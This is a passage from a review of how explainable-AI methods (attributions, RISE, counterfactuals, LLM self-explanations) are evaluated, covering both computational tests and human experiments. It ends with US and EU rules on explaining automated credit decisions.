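On a network that classified news articles, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is less bad than it sounds, because the texts averaged about 44 words, and two random rankings would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02. On the data about criminal defendants, agreement looks better than it is, because there were only seven features. Any two lists of five of them must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

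On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues, who compared eight methods, later explained that the first pair measures slopes and the second measures slopes multiplied by the input. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from methods measuring different quantities, and a user can resolve it by deciding which quantity they need.

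For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole pieces of the picture, usually only a few, based on object outlines, while the gradient methods ranked tens of thousands of single pixels. Two pixel maps can highlight the same dog and still order its pixels quite differently, so these correlations don't show that sampling methods agree and gradient methods don't.

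Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Sarpong and Commey argue that there is usually no point in asking which of two attributions is correct, because each is correct under its own assumptions. That is a fair view of Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, but not of guided backpropagation, whose output barely depends on the model.

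A developer can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing how the model is trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective and lets the developer choose how much disagreement to accept. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

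### Repeated runs and small changes

Sampling methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs. RISE's deletion and insertion scores varied by at most 0.0025 between runs, but these scores are averages over many photographs, so they don't measure how much individual maps vary.

To measure error in single explanations, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and TreeMSR 100 times at each sample size and recorded the largest error for any feature. Even with the most samples that a 48-gigabyte graphics card could hold, neither estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single run of either estimator is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large the error may be, so a user has to repeat it or apply an error formula such as Mayer and Wüthrich's. On a mushroom dataset, 100 runs of KernelSHAP took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in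 25 seconds.

An explanation may also change when the input changes slightly. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites a 2018 study by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola in which sampling methods gave less consistent explanations than gradient methods under such changes. Some of this inconsistency could be sampling noise, which would appear even if the input stayed the same.

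Stability is desirable only if the explanation is also faithful, because an explanation that ignores the input is perfectly stable. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, rotated, shifted and added noise to pictures and found that Grad-CAM's maps for one network, DenseNet121, hardly changed. But those maps highlighted much the same corner for most kinds of defect.

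### A 2026 audit with RISE as the control

Jia and colleagues tested whether an explanation's quality depends on how well the method suits the network. They trained four networks to sort maps of semiconductor wafers into nine types, such as a scratch or a ring of faulty chips. Three of the networks keep a grid of positions up to their last layers, which suits Grad-CAM. For the fourth, a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny), they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch of the picture contributes. They also applied RISE to all four, with 4,000 masks per picture.

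RISE served as a control. If ViT-Tiny got a better deletion score than the other networks only because of how it behaves when pixels disappear, the same gap should appear with RISE. The table gives the deletion scores for the wafers and for MVTec AD, photographs of manufactured products that the networks classified as good or defective.

| Network | Method that uses internals | Wafers: internals | Wafers: RISE | MVTec: internals | MVTec: RISE |
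|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, the gap between the networks almost disappeared with RISE, so most of it came from the other explanation methods. RISE also did far better than those methods, with higher insertion scores for every network. An engineer who looked only at Grad-CAM could have concluded that these networks had no clear reason for their decisions.

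The result depends on how the test removes pixels. Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test for Grad-CAM and attention rollout, blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero. ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 now had the best score, 0.559. They defend zero as the natural choice for wafers, where it means "no chip here", and suggest that blurring may leave traces of a defect. But they did not repeat the test for RISE, whose large lead may be partly due to its masks also setting pixels to zero.

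On MVTec, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE for all three networks. One possible reason is that a product photograph with black holes looks defective. If nearly all the masked pictures score as "defective", they give RISE little information. A finer grid of masks didn't fix the problem, and it made the score much worse for ViT-Tiny. Too few masks may explain this, since a grid with four times as many cells needs about 16 times as many masks, and Jia and colleagues appear to have kept the number at 4,000.

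The other measures on MVTec gave different results. RISE had better insertion scores than Grad-CAM for two of the three networks, and for all three its maps overlapped more with the defects people marked. For ViT-Tiny, attention rollout had a worse deletion score than RISE but matched the marked defects much better. Jia and colleagues treat this part of the study, which used one training run per network and 200 pictures, as exploratory.

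Together with the FunnyBirds and ImageNet results, this does not support a general ranking of sampling above gradients or the reverse. RISE does best when blacking out a region is a reasonable way to remove it and the model can be run on thousands of masked images. When masking creates misleading images or queries are limited, a gradient method may describe the model better with a fraction of the computation. Someone who has the model's weights can run both and investigate the cases where they differ.

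### Larger models and models that write

Methods that need only forward passes can be useful even to people who have the weights, because computing gradients in large networks takes a lot of memory. On DINOv2 ViT-g/14, a vision model with about a billion parameters, Lei You found that DECAF with five stages ranked the parts of objects about as well as Integrated Gradients with 32 steps, with correlations of 0.215 and 0.213. DECAF took 0.3 seconds per picture, compared with 1.4 for Integrated Gradients, and used less than half the memory. Both correlations are low, so neither method predicted the effects of the parts well.

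Sampling also works on models that produce text. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a network that writes captions for pictures. As the score, they used the probability of the next word, given the picture and the words so far. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". They could also make one for a word the network had not chosen, such as "white".

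On a closed model, the number of queries needed depends on what the vendor returns. If one query returns the probability of every word in a supplied caption, 4,000 queries, one per mask, cover the whole caption. If it returns only the next word's probability, this eight-word caption needs 32,000 queries, which take about nine hours at a limit of 60 a minute.

If the service returns only text, a user can still record whether each new caption contains the word "horse". But a yes-or-no answer is noisier than a probability. Its standard deviation can reach 0.5, compared with the 0.2 assumed earlier for RISE's scores, so the same precision could take about six times as many masks.

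### Scoring counterfactuals

Deletion and insertion tests need a ranking of features, which counterfactuals don't provide. The basic test of a counterfactual is whether the model gives the changed input a different decision, which one query can check. Researchers then compare valid counterfactuals on other qualities, which often conflict. Three counterfactuals for the toy input (1, 1, 1), all of which lead to rejection, illustrate these conflicts.

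| Counterfactual | Score | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 1, 1) | 0.49 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 1) | 0.49 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| (0.3, 1, 1) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The top one has the smallest sum of changes, and the middle one has the smallest straight-line distance. The bottom one has the largest of both, but it is the only one that would still lead to rejection if the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

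Averaging such measures can hide the quality that matters to a particular user. An applicant who wants the smallest change would prefer Wachter's method to GradCFA, even though GradCFA has the higher average. An applicant who expects the lender to retrain its model needs a counterfactual that clears the decision boundary by some margin.

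## Experiments with people: what explanations let them do

Someone who works with a model may want to make better decisions with its help, predict what it will do, or find out whether something is wrong with it. A person can do one of these well without doing the others well, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a loan officer who accepts every recommendation from an accurate model will decide well without understanding the model at all. When the model is wrong about an applicant, the right decision is the opposite of the right prediction of the model's answer.

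### Deciding with a model's help

The largest body of evidence is about decisions. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants classified cases with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation, and were scored on the share they got right. Because the tasks differed, Haag divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation of participants' scores.

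| What people with a prediction and an explanation are compared with | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without experiments at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same as the second row, attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
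| The same as the second row, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same as the second row, counterfactuals and anchors only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 15 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 would mean about eight more correct decisions in a hundred, and a difference of 0.09 would mean slightly more than one. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because they come from partly different experiments. But the comparison with the prediction alone involved 7,706 participants, and its result makes a large average benefit from explanations unlikely.

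Even the small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, which could be high if, for example, the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups or excluded participants afterwards. The gain from adding an explanation was 0.28 in high-risk experiments and 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the average gain is not statistically significant.

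The differences between kinds of explanation were not significant either. The average for counterfactuals is particularly hard to interpret because Haag counted anchors in the same group. Anchors show what preserves a decision, while counterfactuals show what reverses it, so the average could hide a benefit from one and harm from the other. Its confidence interval is also wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

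An average effect near zero can also combine a gain in accuracy when the AI is right with a loss when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people accept 80% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With two options to choose from, they get 74 decisions right, 64 by accepting correct advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. If an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, they get 72 + 8 = 80 right, although they are no better at spotting mistakes. If the researcher had chosen cases so that the AI was wrong half the time, they would have got 65 right with or without the explanation.

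Experiments have found that explanations can increase or reduce over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing each effect. It also describes experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, people identified birds less accurately when the explanations were wrong, and non-experts were affected most. In another, on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards on their own.

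Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied reliance on AI with 288 people who each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw similar cases, attributions, rules or counterfactuals. The odds that a participant agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. Explanations mattered less, as the planned analysis found no significant advantage in accuracy for attributions, and pairwise comparisons found no significant differences between any of the conditions.

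The coefficients from an exploratory analysis, however, suggest that when the AI was wrong, people who saw a counterfactual had about 2.4 times the odds of deciding correctly, and that when the AI was right, counterfactuals made almost no difference. If so, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice without losing confidence in good advice, as a good explanation should. But Cau and Spano found this pattern only after their planned comparison had shown no effect, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Participants also found the counterfactuals harder to understand.

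Most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies included groups that received this feedback.

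Their standard is stricter than Haag's, because they compare the accuracy of the person and the AI working together with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Suppose people get 70% right alone, the AI gets 85%, the two together get 80%, and an explanation raises this to 81%. The explanation helped by Haag's standard, but it fails the stricter one because the team is still 4 points below the AI alone. The person would have done better to accept every AI recommendation.

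By this standard, teams with explanations but no feedback did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams with both did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reading is that feedback lets people learn what the explanations look like when the AI is wrong. However, none of the 74 studies gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. Studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the effects stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time.

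### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation tests understanding more directly, because participants have to predict the model's output instead of the right answer. But participants can predict well without understanding the model. Anyone who recognises dogs can predict most outputs of an accurate dog classifier without an explanation. An explanation can also reveal the output. A participant who sees the KernelSHAP values for the test case can add them to the baseline score to get the model's score, without learning anything about the model.

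In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people predicted a model's answers better after seeing explanations than before. They also used counterfactual simulation, in which people see the model's answer to one input and predict its answer to a changed version. The explanation is for the original input, so it is less likely to give away the answer. Results of such experiments have varied with the kind of explanation and the dataset, and some explanations have not helped.

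Baer and colleagues removed both problems by inventing the AI and the task. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A and class B. A curve belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid the important one, so nobody could find it without help. A heatmap marked its location, but the location was random and gave no hint of the class. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers to 20 more without feedback.

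For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it only partly covered the important stretch, but kept its colours and smoothness the same. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Overlap with the important stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the rule | People who described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 | 6 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 | 1 |
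| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 | 7 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 | 9 |

At 70% overlap, accuracy was already close to guessing, and making the heatmap worse had little further effect. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Two methods that differ on a computational measure of faithfulness, such as deletion or insertion scores, could therefore be equally useful or equally useless to people, so small improvements on these measures need to be checked against human results before anyone treats them as useful.

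The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 75% right. Better explanations seem to have helped more by increasing the number of people who worked out how to use them than by helping everyone a little.

Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlighted area without being able to describe what they had learned. But a person who has to explain a decision to an applicant, or judge whether the model's rule is fair, needs to be able to state the rule.

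The experiment shows a limit that also applies to LIME and RISE heatmaps. The perfect heatmap showed participants where the evidence was, but they still had to work out what to look for there. Similarly, if a heatmap highlights a dog's head in a photograph, the viewer has to guess whether the ears, the fur or the collar mattered.

Baer and colleagues had no group without a heatmap, so they cannot tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them. The AI was also always right and followed a simple rule. Real attributions have errors other than a sideways shift, and people can often make up for a bad explanation by guessing sensibly about the task.

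Evidence from real saliency maps is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. Baer and colleagues describe experiments by Colin and co-authors in which people learned from saliency maps and the AI's answers, then predicted its answers to new images. A method's scores on computational tests had no clear correlation with how well people predicted, and on some datasets the correlation was negative. The methods' maps also differed in detail and complexity, so a more faithful map may simply have been harder to read.

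*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments on counterfactuals that reached nearly opposite results. Van der Waa and co-authors found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved predictions but did not reliably increase confidence or trust. Two experiments can't settle whether counterfactuals help people predict a model's output, but they do make it risky to substitute satisfaction ratings for a prediction test.

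### Finding a model's faults

The best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a fault is in the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which highlighted the snow. After seeing the explanations, more students named snow as a feature the classifier used, and fewer trusted the classifier.

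This was a favourable test for LIME because snow is easy to see and name, it fills a separate part of the picture, and the students knew it has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf. The students also saw the same predictions a second time, which might have helped even without a heatmap.

Real faults of this kind are hard to find by ordinary testing. A correlation is spurious when a feature goes with the right answer in the data but isn't a valid reason for it, and a model that exploits one has learned a shortcut. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so the model's accuracy stays high. For example,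 a model that identifies wolves by the snow around them still does well if every wolf in the test set also stands in snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artificial signals to images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, measures of how strongly a concept chosen by a person affects the output, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

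A heatmap would fail here because it can mark the background but cannot show that the blur mattered rather than the trees. LIME similarly cannot mark a sepia tint. A concept measure has a different weakness, because someone has to think of the concept "blur" before measuring it.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attributions pointed to a spurious signal that the model did not use. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a fault, and a reviewer using heatmaps flags 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer flags 6 faulty models and 27 sound ones, so more than four in five alarms are false.

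A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. It evaluates them by comparing explanations of models that use a spurious signal with explanations of models that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the fault. This is a weaker result than showing that a person would notice the fault, because someone inspecting a suspect model usually has no sound version to compare it with.

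A suspicion raised by a heatmap is most useful when someone tests it. Anyone with query access can paste a husky onto a snowy background and see whether the classifier labels it a wolf. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a similar automated test for text, which uses explanations to choose edits that weaken valid correlations and strengthen spurious ones. With tests like these, a false alarm from the heatmap wastes a few queries and does little other harm.

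Counterfactual images might reveal faults that heatmaps don't show, since a changed picture can show a sharper background or a different colour. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, so their negative result doesn't apply to them. The result also isn't evidence that people would recognise such a change as the important one.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write its own explanation without gradients or thousands of masked inputs. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. This text is more output from the same model, whereas an attribution comes from measuring how the output responds to changes in the input. The text can sound convincing without reflecting what produced the answer, but it may still help people predict the model's behavior.

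Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

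The gain in accuracy was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, chance would often produce a difference that large. The rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to chance, and the small gain in accuracy did not justify it.

Participants' comments help explain the result. The explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned school programmes that give free lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and this misled a participant about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

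Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains are not directly comparable with the human result, partly because the models could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, so language models are a poor substitute for human participants on this task.

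This matters for *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the most direct comparison between attributions and models' own explanations, because all its predictors were language models. Three small language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's second answer from its first, with and without an explanation of the first. The attributions came from MExGen, a sampling method for models that write text, and a template turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

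| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Attribution: most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Attribution: most important word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attributions that named a whole sentence were more useful than the model's own justification, which suggests that a sampling method can still compete with a fluent explanation. Attributions that named a single word were useless, even though the same method chose the word. Rewording the sentence attributions to make them more fluent than the plain template removed most of their benefit.

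The chain of thought did best, but apparently not mainly because it revealed how the particular model worked. Llama's chain of thought improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the text. One question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. That observation would help anyone predict any competent reader's answer.

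Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the original model's answers, with and without explanations as extra training material. Only the chains of thought consistently helped, although the attributions had been useful as hints for a single prediction.

### Why people feel informed when they are not

In the experiment with curves, 59% of the people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, people's predictions were close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmap was perfect, and in most cases almost not at all when it was not. Baer and colleagues had made all the heatmaps look alike, and participants had no independent way to check them, which is usually also true for users of real saliency maps.

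People judge their own understanding by indirect signs. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which applies psychological research on confidence to AI explanations, lists fluency, familiarity and coherence among them. An explanation that is easy to read and fits what a person already believes will feel right, whether or not it describes the model accurately. For example, a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog is reassuring even if the classifier relied on the grass.

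Ratings of counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Domnich and colleagues analysed a set of 30 counterfactual explanations that 206 people had rated for satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted that the changes would bring the promised result. But participants couldn't make the changes and apply again to find out whether that trust was justified. Someone who likes one quality of an explanation may also rate the others generously, so the correlations don't show what caused the satisfaction.

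People's preferences are still useful when an explanation is meant as advice. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people which counterfactuals they preferred. Their choices matched the nearest counterfactual, by the usual distance measures, only 64% of the time. People may find one change harder than another of the same numerical size, and a model of how people weigh that effort predicted their choices 84% of the time. A loan applicant's judgment of that effort is better than a distance formula's estimate, but the applicant has no special insight into whether the lender's model would approve the changed application.

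Explanations don't always inflate confidence. In the first of two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of apartments and could hand any case to an AI. Beforehand, one group saw plots of SHAP values showing how each feature affected the AI's predictions overall, and the other group saw no explanation. These explanations were global, so the result may not carry over to explanations of single decisions.

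Agents without the plots overestimated their own success rate by 43 percentage points, and those with the plots by 29. The plots made agents less sure of themselves but not significantly better at pricing apartments. Agents with the plots handed over 54% of the cases, compared with 41% for those without, and the average error across all cases fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

For one apartment, the agents had to choose before they saw any details. In these cases the plots did not improve the agents' own price estimates, so the improvement elsewhere probably came from choosing better which cases to keep. Across the two experiments, the effect appeared mainly when the plots showed that the AI weighed the features differently from the participant, which gave the participant a reason for doubt. Even with the plots, the agents kept too many cases, since the AI alone would have had an average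 error of about €114,000.

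## Explanations in use: credit, law and medicine

A US lender that refuses someone credit must be ready to give the reasons, even if a model with hundreds of features made the decision. The lender usually has full access to its own model, so it can run almost any explanation method, but working out which explanation the law requires is harder.

### What a US lender has to tell a refused applicant

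The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover "adverse actions", meaning refusals of credit and certain unfavourable changes to existing accounts. The lender must either state its principal reasons for the action or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore contain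 much less information than an attribution or a counterfactual.

The accuracy requirement still rules out some attributions. Conditional Shapley values can attribute part of a prediction to a feature that the model never uses, and a lender that gave that feature as a reason would be naming a factor it had not scored. Interventional Shapley values avoid this problem.

An explanation of the model may also cover only part of the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions among large banks, gives the example of a lender that approves applicants with credit scores of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and looks more closely at the rest. If an employee reviews one of these remaining applications and rejects it, the reasons must come from both the score and the review, and a method that only queries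 the model cannot supply the employee's reasons.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. In the first, issued in 2022, it had told lenders that using a black-box algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* summarises. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not fit the case.

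In April 2026 the CFPB also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under that test, a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that neither step changed the duty to send notices or the commentary on accuracy. Lenders that use black-box models must still give accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to find them.

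Some states require more. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks can show this data without using an explanation method. An applicant could then spot a debt that belongs to someone else, but couldn't tell from the data alone whether that debt affected the decision.

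### From Shapley values to reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method they developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The bank first picks a reference profile that the model would approve. It then subtracts the reference's log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) from the applicant's. Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, divides this difference among the factors by computing Shapley values with the reference as the baseline. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for the adverse decision.

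The method only needs to query the model, so it also works for decision trees. With ten factors, an exact answer takes 1,024 model runs. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task because the applicant and the reference may be too far apart for a linear surrogate to fit well.

The choice of reference values is open. Lenders commonly use very favourable values for every factor, but Nair and colleagues suggest that medians might be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is a counterfactual. A lender can compute this point first and then use Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the boundary. They reason that a notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, and one of the two example methods in the CFPB's commentary compares the applicant with people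 who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

Even when a refused applicant is compared only with applicants who passed, the main reason given for the refusal can depend on which of them are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, late payments accounted for the largest part of the score gap. Compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit did. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons, but an applicant told about late payments might wait, while one told about revolving credit might pay down a card.

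Interactions between factors cause a different problem, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with an invented applicant. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
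| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant needs a fall of 3.5 to qualify. Correcting the credit use figure would be enough, but correcting only late payments or only inquiries would not. If the credit bureau had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

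Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example. But like occlusion, it would assign no importance to either of two bad factors when either alone is enough to trigger the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender must justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice, because the accuracy requirement doesn't determine how to treat interactions.

Vendors already sell Shapley-based reasons to lenders. In *Model Explainability* (2025), the vendor Zest AI describes its own methods as accurate and empirically validated. Blattner and Spiess ran a more independent test with the research organisation FinRegLab, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Seven companies, including Zest AI, applied their tools to identical credit models built from real credit records, and the researchers also tested open-source tools. Some tools identified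 relevant information about the models' behaviour, but none was best across all the tasks, which also included checking for discrimination and for how models perform when conditions change.

Widespread use of a method shows that lenders find it practical. It is weak evidence that the reasons the method gives are right, and it doesn't show whether they help applicants. Testing whether they help would require following refused applicants and comparing how those who received different kinds of notice fared when they reapplied.

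### The right to an explanation in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated credit assessments in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after such an assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

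That suggestion is close to a counterfactual, though the court did not prescribe a method. A company that claims its model is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could test an explanation against the model, which the customer can't do.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation.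 If a lender can only query a closed model it has bought, a sampling method or a query-based search for counterfactuals may be all it can run without the vendor's help.

It is now less clear when this right takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that nobody can invoke it until the rules on such systems apply. The court's ruling interprets the data protection law and doesn't depend on this timetable.

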